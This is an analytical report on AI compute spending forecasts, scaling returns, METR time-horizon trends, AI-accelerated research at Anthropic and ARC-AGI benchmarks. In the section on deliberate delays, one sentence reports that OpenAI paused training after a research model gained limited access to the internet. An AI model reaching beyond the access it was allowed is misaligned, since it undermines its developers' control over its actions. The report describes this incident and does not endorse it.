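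Morgan Stanley expects the combined data center capacity of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to rise from about 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 in 2028. Running at full capacity all year, 144 gigawatts of data centers would use about 4% of the electricity the world generates. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that AI would use 1.2% in 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the four companies also run ordinary cloud services and no data center runs at full capacity all year, but power demand is clearly growing faster than in Epoch AI's central case.

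Data affects spending only indirectly, by limiting what companies can usefully do with compute. Epoch AI projects training runs of 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size would use a model with about 29 trillion parameters and 580 trillion tokens of text. That is more than half of all public human-written text, even by Epoch AI's highest estimate. Reinforcement learning and inference need much less human text, and companies can use nearly any amount of compute on them. A shortage of text would therefore change how companies use their chips before it stopped them from buying more.

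### Longer waits for each step

Time is a constraint of its own, because larger projects take longer to complete. In 2025 Epoch AI compared the main obstacle at each level of a laboratory's investment in compute:

| What the laboratory has to do | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
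| Build a data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait between investing in compute and seeing the results grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. This slows growth because cautious investors pay for ten times as much compute, then see whether the resulting products earn money before deciding on the next increase. A longer wait for results delays each decision. By simple extrapolation, a single company would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030. Epoch AI adjusted for the longer waits and moved the date to about 2035.

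Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be half as large. xAI had built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Investors might also stop waiting for results, as they largely have. OpenAI's spending on compute grew 2.2-fold in the year before the estimate and roughly tripled in 2026. Morgan Stanley says the hyperscalers are already building for the demand they expect between 2027 and 2029. Ordering before they know the returns avoids the delay, but it leaves them with more to lose if the demand does not come.

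Construction plans give some support to the idea of a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On its list of planned sites, Colossus 2 becomes the largest in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site passes it until October 2027. The largest site on the list, Meta's Hyperion, is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, when the trend would give about five million. Companies may have plans that Epoch AI has not found, though at the end of 2026 it is hard to hide a site that will open in early 2028.

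OpenAI's own plans suggest the same. Its power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. It expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year between 2025 and 2027.

### What the banks expect for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters in late 2026 agreed that spending on AI would rise very sharply in 2027, and most expected much slower growth the year after. In a November report summarized by the news site 央广网 in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026), JPMorgan's strategists expect capital expenditure on AI to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off from early 2028. 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026) names the strategists as Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum.

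Goldman Sachs counts more broadly, including all companies worldwide. In November it projected that AI investment would reach $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives an older figure for 2028, from August, as a share of the economy. The market research firm TrendForce covers nine American and Chinese cloud companies and expects their capital spending to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

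| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI-related capital expenditure | A little over half the 2027 figure | $1.4 trillion | Nearly flat from early in the year |
| Morgan Stanley | Data centers of four hyperscalers | $917 billion | $1.47 trillion | $1.64 trillion (+12%) |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment worldwide | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion | Rises from 1.3% to 1.4% of world output |
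| TrendForce | All capital expenditure of nine cloud companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | No figure |

Goldman Sachs' ratios imply a slowdown too. If the world economy grows by about 5% in dollar terms, a rise from 1.3% to 1.4% of output means AI investment grows by about 13% in 2028, close to Morgan Stanley's 12%. The research firm Capital Economics expects a fall of about 10%.

The banks give different reasons. Morgan Stanley points to shortages of chips, racks, land, power and labor, and to the data centers that companies have already built ahead of demand. JPMorgan puts more weight on financing. It estimates that the industry will add 151 gigawatts of data centers between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its figure for 2027, so this estimate also implies flat spending. The $1.7 trillion of extra debt that JPMorgan thought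 possible in August would cover about a quarter of the total. The bank expects another $2.9 trillion in equity, mainly from the companies' own cash.

Morgan Stanley's reassuring account of the hyperscalers' finances is harder to follow. The bank expects their operating cash flow to rise to $1.23 trillion in 2028 and their need for new debt to fall to $90 billion. But capital expenditure of $1.64 trillion would exceed that cash flow by $410 billion, so about $320 billion would have to come from elsewhere, such as leases, outside partners or savings.

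Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* reports a consensus among analysts that hyperscaler spending will take until 2030 to double from about $1 trillion in 2026. Apollo's funds led the lending for Anthropic's chips, so its warning runs against its own business interests. Some of the apparent disagreement about when growth will slow is only a difference in wording. 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026) reports that economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect AI investment to grow more slowly as early as 2027. By TrendForce's figures, spending rose 106% in 2026 and will rise 60% in 2027, which is a lower growth rate but the largest dollar increase ever.

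These forecasters have tended to underestimate spending. In an earlier note, Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, and said spending could exceed analysts' estimates at the time by up to $200 billion. By August 2026 analysts expected about $800 billion. TrendForce has already raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. A forecast of flat spending in 2028 could also be too low, although building ahead of demand makes a pause more likely than in earlier years.

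A rough calculation converts the forecasts into computing capacity. It starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The total tripled that year, so about 13 million of these were sold in 2025, and 2.5-fold growth brings annual sales to about 33 million in 2026. The calculation assumes that spending then grows 60% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, as Morgan Stanley expects, and stays flat afterward, while a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. The last column shows what OpenAI and Anthropic would need if they held 20% of the total at the end of 2026 and then quadrupled their compute every year.

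| | Added during the year (millions) | World total (millions) | Growth of the total | Needed by the two leaders (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold | 11 |
| 2027 | 69 | 123 | 2.3-fold | 43 |
| 2028 | 101 | 224 | 1.8-fold | 171 |
| 2029 | 131 | 355 | 1.6-fold | 682 |
| 2030 | 170 | 525 | 1.5-fold | |

Even if spending stays flat from 2028, the world would have about 525 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, not far below the 600 million that Epoch AI projected in 2025. Epoch AI says more generally that a slowdown would not be a "wall". But fourfold growth at the two leading companies becomes impossible in 2029, when it would take almost twice the computing power in existence. The calculation does not subtract chips that owners retire, and the totals would be lower if memory and chips stayed expensive.

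Epoch AI's older study of the same subject, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), found that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit, followed by chips and then data. It estimated that one developer might have 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, within a range of 20 million to 400 million. A fifth of the 2030 total in the table is also about 100 million, so the chip estimate has held up well.

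The 2024 study projected single campuses of one to five gigawatts by 2030. The campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach the lower end of that range years early, with 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. The study's discussion of money is more out of date, because it left open whether companies would be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and the industry as a whole now spends that much every year. The study also appeared a month before the first reasoning model, so it contains little about the compute now used for reinforcement learning and long answers.

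### Whether customers will pay for it

Lenders and shareholders will keep funding this spending only if revenue follows. Goldman Sachs estimated in September that five US hyperscalers would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next few years to break even on their investment, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of the capacity, were together spending about $90 billion a year in 2026. If OpenAI's spending triples again and Anthropic's quadruples, their combined spending in a year will be about $310 billion. Some of that will go to other suppliers, but it would still bring the hyperscalers close to the $300 billion they need, whereas a year without growth would leave them far short.

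Until the summer of 2026, AI companies' revenue gave little reason to doubt that spending on compute could keep growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) tracked annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's tripled in a year to over $40 billion by August 2026, and Anthropic's grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold in 2026 by August.

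OpenAI's revenue then appeared to stop growing. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing". In the third quarter, the company reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

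The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while the lower figure for OpenAI does not include them in full. Axios reported in October that an earlier estimate of $70 billion for OpenAI had used Anthropic's method. That estimate was slightly higher than Anthropic's July figure, so Anthropic's lead is partly due to accounting. The difference in accounting does not explain Anthropic's faster growth, because its own figure rose sevenfold in seven months.

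Two flat months at OpenAI are weak evidence of a lasting change, especially since it sells subscriptions and programming tools to customers who can switch to a rival within days. If they switched to Anthropic, the industry's total revenue would still be growing, and lenders as a group would have little reason to withdraw. The stall is more serious for OpenAI's ability to meet its own commitments. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, puts those commitments at $750 billion over the coming years, about 15 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. Anthropic's $517 billion is about eight times its revenue in July. Neither company can meet its commitments from its present income, so a lender to either one is relying on several more years of rapid growth.

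Bank of America's economists see risks whether AI investment keeps growing rapidly or collapses. Continued double-digit growth could push up wages and prices, and central banks usually respond to inflation by raising interest rates. A sudden collapse would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs. JPMorgan's economists instead expect a benign slowdown, but they warn that worries about AI investment are magnified when the economy depends on it for growth.

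### Deliberate delays

A laboratory can also slow down by choice. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behavior match what its developers intend). OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

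Such pauses are short compared with the trends. At fourfold growth a year, a company's compute increases by about 17% in six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. The company can also use the chips for customers and experiments during the pause.

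Anthropic's leases make a long pause much more expensive than a short one. The company owes five years of payments on its racks whether or not it trains anything on them, and it needs better models to earn the money for them. A company that wanted to stop for a year would have to persuade its lenders first or earn enough from its existing models to cover its payments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its compute between uses, and says it would expect the figures to change if laboratories agreed to slow down together. Outsiders would need such figures to notice a slowdown, because counts of chips and data centers would keep rising while the laboratories slowed down.

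## How much capability each increase in compute buys

Even if laboratories published how they divide their compute, outsiders would still need to know how much each extra chip improves the models. Some observers see steady progress over many years, while others see improvements that each require far more compute than the last, but both can be describing the same curve.

### One curve, two charts

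The part of a model's loss that training can remove roughly follows a power law:

removable loss = k × C^(−a)

The removable loss is k/C^a, where C is training compute, k is a constant, and a sets how quickly the loss shrinks as compute grows. Halving this loss always takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, that is about 100 times as much for a model like Chinchilla.

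Suppose the first model costs $100 million to train. Halving its removable loss takes a $10 billion model, and halving it again takes a $1 trillion model. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the three models are evenly spaced along a straight line, which looks like steady progress. If cost is instead plotted on a linear scale in dollars, the first two are close together on that axis and the third is a hundred times farther out. The logarithmic chart suits a forecaster who expects budgets to keep multiplying, while the dollar chart is more useful to funders because it shows how much more each halving costs.

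The dollar figures hold only for one date. If each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, the cost of that result falls almost fourfold a year. The $10 billion model would then cost $100 million after about three and a half years. It is much less certain that methods would improve that quickly if budgets stayed flat.

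Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on how capability is measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. A test score has to flatten as it nears 100%, while the time horizon of the same models can keep doubling. A claim about diminishing returns is therefore precise only if it specifies the measure.

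### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued from the dollar chart in a series of essays. In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, he accepted that scaling had produced very impressive systems but called the returns "shockingly unimpressive". He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that halving the error takes a million times as much compute. A million is about 2²⁰, so his figure corresponds to a = 0.05, the exponent in a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020. That law assumes all of the loss can be removed, which is the main reason his figure is so much larger than 100.

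Ord's most influential analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared how much reasoning models improve with more reinforcement learning during training and with more inference compute for each answer. He used OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or about 100 times as much inference compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added about 15 points, and a tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30.

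The essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses a chart from the o3 launch as a check. Training for o1 covered three orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute, and o3 added a fourth. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over that range.

Poor returns did not matter much at first, because reinforcement learning started from a very low base. Suppose it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining:

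| Increase in reinforcement learning | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | About 2 times |
| 1,000 times | 11 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times |

The increases in the first two rows cost little, and a company can make them in a year or two. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by about 5.5, and the one after it by about nine. Ord concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning would soon become impractical and that most later gains would have to come from longer reasoning. If an answer costs one cent, 100 times as much reasoning raises the cost of a billion answers from $10 million to $1 billion.

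Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. It also called the data on reinforcement learning sparse, and Ord knew of no reinforcement learning training curves from OpenAI for any test but AIME. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds. If a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot, the extra cost may be well worth paying.

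The exchange rate also cannot hold everywhere. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, so a model without that training would probably gain little from 100 times as many tokens. Ord's figure describes how the two kinds of compute traded off for a few OpenAI models on one kind of problem.

Later models gave Ord some support. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not brought very large jumps. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, which is close to Ord's argument.

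The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, also works out to tenfold a year. This is evidence against the gains ending soon, but not against Ord's claim about how much compute they require, because the companies do not publish how much they used for reinforcement learning or inference. The gains may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It did not find the same speed-up on a machine learning test that gives models no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

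### A model that ties time horizon to compute

Ord's analysis covers one test. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how the time horizon would respond if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. The first says that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better methods. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how methods improve:

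dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, with each percentage gain in A taking more experiments than the last.

From the first equation, the growth rate of the time horizon is γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A), where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. From the second, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a laboratory's research compute, both grow at one rate, g, and the equations combine into:

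growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant, and growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. These growth rates are logarithmic, so if something quadruples every year, halving its growth rate makes it double every year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are the same and only the compute differs. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for both families. A single slope explained most of the variation across 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The trend leveled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount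 of text, which is inefficient for the largest. Adjusting for that raised R² to 0.949.

The estimated slope is 0.454, so doubling the time horizon with unchanged methods would take about 4.6 times as much training compute, and making it ten times longer would take about 160 times as much.

Most of the time horizons were converted from other test scores rather than measured directly, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. A curve with gradually falling returns fits slightly better than a straight line. The test holds methods fixed, so it can support the first equation but not the second.

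Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. If the old trend continued, models would succeed at half of one-month tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years rather than four, because that milestone is farther away and more of the progress toward it would happen during the slow period. If returns also fall gradually, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

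High reliability generally requires much more compute. In another essay, outlined in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, its time horizon at 99% success is 1/69 of its horizon at 50%. With the slope of 0.454, raising success on a given task from 50% to 99% would take about 11,000 times as much effective compute. This estimate combines two rough models, but it shows how the 50% horizon can grow quickly while reliable work still takes far more compute.

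Whitfill and colleagues' main assumption is that compute for experiments, not researchers' work, limits how fast methods improve. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without extra hardware. In an appendix, they relax the assumption by adding human staff, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix does not include AI systems that do the research themselves.

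### The faster trend of 2026

A year later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the paper. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. One month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so at that pace models would succeed at half of one-month tasks around September 2027. The paper's projection, assuming no slowdown, was 2029.

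A faster trend can fit the first equation in several ways. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the equation gives a doubling time of 6.6 months. The table shows how far each quantity would have to change on its own to bring that down to 3.6:

| If only this changed | Earlier value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute, with methods improving in step | 4.5-fold a year | 16-fold a year |
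| Improvement in methods | 3.5-fold a year | 36-fold a year |
| Gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute | 0.45% | 0.84% |

Most of the speed-up must come from better methods, a larger gain per unit of effective compute, or the way METR measures, because faster growth in compute can't explain it. Spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and a dollar did not buy four times as much computation as the year before.

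METR changed its tasks. Its earlier set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and by early 2026 the best models were close to that limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

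The new tasks cannot explain the whole change, because Greenblatt's figure of 135 days (4.4 months) came from the old set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A possible bias from giving harder tasks to stronger professionals remains untested. It would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with those for easier tasks, and could change the doubling time.

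Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which makes the speed-up more striking. Models passed through that range before March 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour, so the old trend included some doublings, absent from the new one, that required little improvement in ability.

Software tasks in particular could plausibly show a larger gain per unit of compute. Total training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, but companies could increase the small part used for reinforcement learning much faster, and they aimed much of it at programming. Whitfill and colleagues' model has a single quantity for training compute, so it cannot represent this shift. If the shift explains the speed-up, the speed-up should fade as reinforcement learning becomes a large share of total training compute.

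The new results also include tasks that involve judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month figure therefore applies mainly to work that a program can check, though Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

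The remaining explanation is that methods are improving faster because AI systems now do part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

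METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

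Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos was released, with no other change in pace. Unreleased internal models make a lasting change in pace more likely.

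METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of it doing so.

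Readers cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, the quantity that would have to reach 36-fold a year in the table above. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

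The time-horizon trend gives weaker support for a recent doubling in the pace of progress than it first appears to. The doubling time had already fallen from seven months to 4.4 by August 2025. The later fall to 3.6 months is an acceleration of only about 20%, and it covers the period in which METR credits AI with most of the gain. However, a trend fitted over several years may hide a change in the last few months, and this one leaves out unreleased models.

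A small experiment is consistent with METR's assessment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants a model and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one task, whose result is quick to measure. It also compared two models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger.

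### Why experiments may still need compute

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if hardware grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra puts the necessary increase at about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

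Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The two numbers agree, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up and a considerably higher or lower figure would also fit the calculation.

If AI can supply that much labor, progress no longer has to follow the compute budget as Whitfill and colleagues' second equation requires. Better models can do more research on the same chips, and that research produces still better models, even if hardware keeps growing at the same rate. Spending still matters, because the AI systems doing the research also need chips.

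The computing time that experiments need limits how much faster researchers can speed up AI progress. Suppose that testing an idea takes six days of a researcher's work and four days of computation. Making the researcher ten times faster shortens the cycle from ten days to 4.6. Even if the researcher's work took no time, the cycle would still take four days, only 2.5 times as fast as before. A laboratory needs more chips to test more ideas at the same time.

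Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic did that. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for research. Ten times the labor alone makes progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to give them more compute. If Anthropic raised both in proportion, AI accounts for 55% of their joint effect. Splitting METR's 80% this way gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

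METR's exclusion of training compute does not rebut his argument, because training the final model may take only a small part of a laboratory's research compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume a tenth in one calculation. Anthropic could also have moved chips from serving customers to experiments without buying more. If serving customers took 60% of its compute and research took the rest, moving a third of the customer share to research would raise research compute by half.

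Tadepalli does not know what Anthropic did, so he infers it from what a sensible company would do. His estimate also assumes that the price of compute does not rise with the amount the company buys. Chips were scarce in 2026, which makes a full proportional increase in compute less likely and AI's share of the credit larger. But he calculates that AI would account for the whole 80% only if the price of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

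Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, holds to the contrary that growth in labor accelerated while growth in compute did not. He thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, though compute could still become one later. Some methods may also work only at larger scale, so researchers could not discover them without bigger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can buy more compute for experiments.

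A record of Anthropic's experiment compute over the past two years would largely settle this disagreement. Anthropic has released a first snapshot of how it allocates its compute, but one snapshot cannot show whether experiment compute grew faster than before. Banks expect spending to grow more slowly from 2028, which would be a harder test. Growth in the time horizon should slow soon afterward if Whitfill and colleagues are right about experiments, but not if AI labor can replace enough of those experiments.

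## Weaknesses once called limits, and what removed them

A time horizon averages over many tasks, so a rising trend does not show why a model can do something it could not do a year earlier. Individual weaknesses can be more informative if critics called them design limits before anyone knew whether engineers could fix them. The three ARC-AGI tests are the best-documented case. Chollet built the first in 2019 to measure how well a system learns skills it has not practiced. According to The Decoder, some researchers thought models' persistently low scores on it showed the limits of making models larger.

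### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of colored grids. One rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule, which differs from task to task, and apply it to a new grid. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and between them solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

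Four years of larger models raised the top score on ARC-AGI only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a summary by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much inference compute, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its errors. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that OpenAI had trained the system on the test's public training set. The result combined reinforcement learning, very long reasoning and practice on similar puzzles, and outsiders could not separate their contributions.

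Later systems reached respectable scores with other methods. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which describes a network of about seven million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading language model. The network passes its draft answer through the same few layers repeatedly, and it solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1. This result came from a changed architecture and training on similar puzzles, with very little scaling.

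ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but uses harder rules. It includes only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved. In that year's contest, which limits entrants to modest hardware without internet access, the best system scored 24%. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* shows that commercial models without those limits had reached 89.2% by June 2026 and 95.8% by November.

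One contest entry gives an idea of what produced the gain. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write small programs to transform the grids, then test the programs on the examples. Another copy inspects the results and revises the answers. Much of the remaining work went into compressing a 176-billion-parameter model to run on four modest chips. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

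Quite different systems also made progress. Case and Danger's program, which has no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public tasks at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. A language model that writes programs, a hand-built search and a tiny network can each solve a share of these puzzles, so a high score is poor evidence that a system has any particular ability.

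### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid and a list of available actions, but has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new mechanics.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person used by the number the AI used, then squaring the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A score below 1% can therefore come from failing nearly everything or from finishing the games very inefficiently, and the early models mostly failed.

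The human standard is also easy to misread. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people and states that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. On the 25 public games, the records show 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, so about 42% of attempts succeeded. To score 100%, a system must finish every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it, which very few people could do.

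In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why both models scored under half a percent. Most often, a model identified an action's effect but not how to use it to win. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth action that one control rotated a container, and soon afterward that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions with a false assumption about what clicking did, then failed the second level because it kept that assumption.

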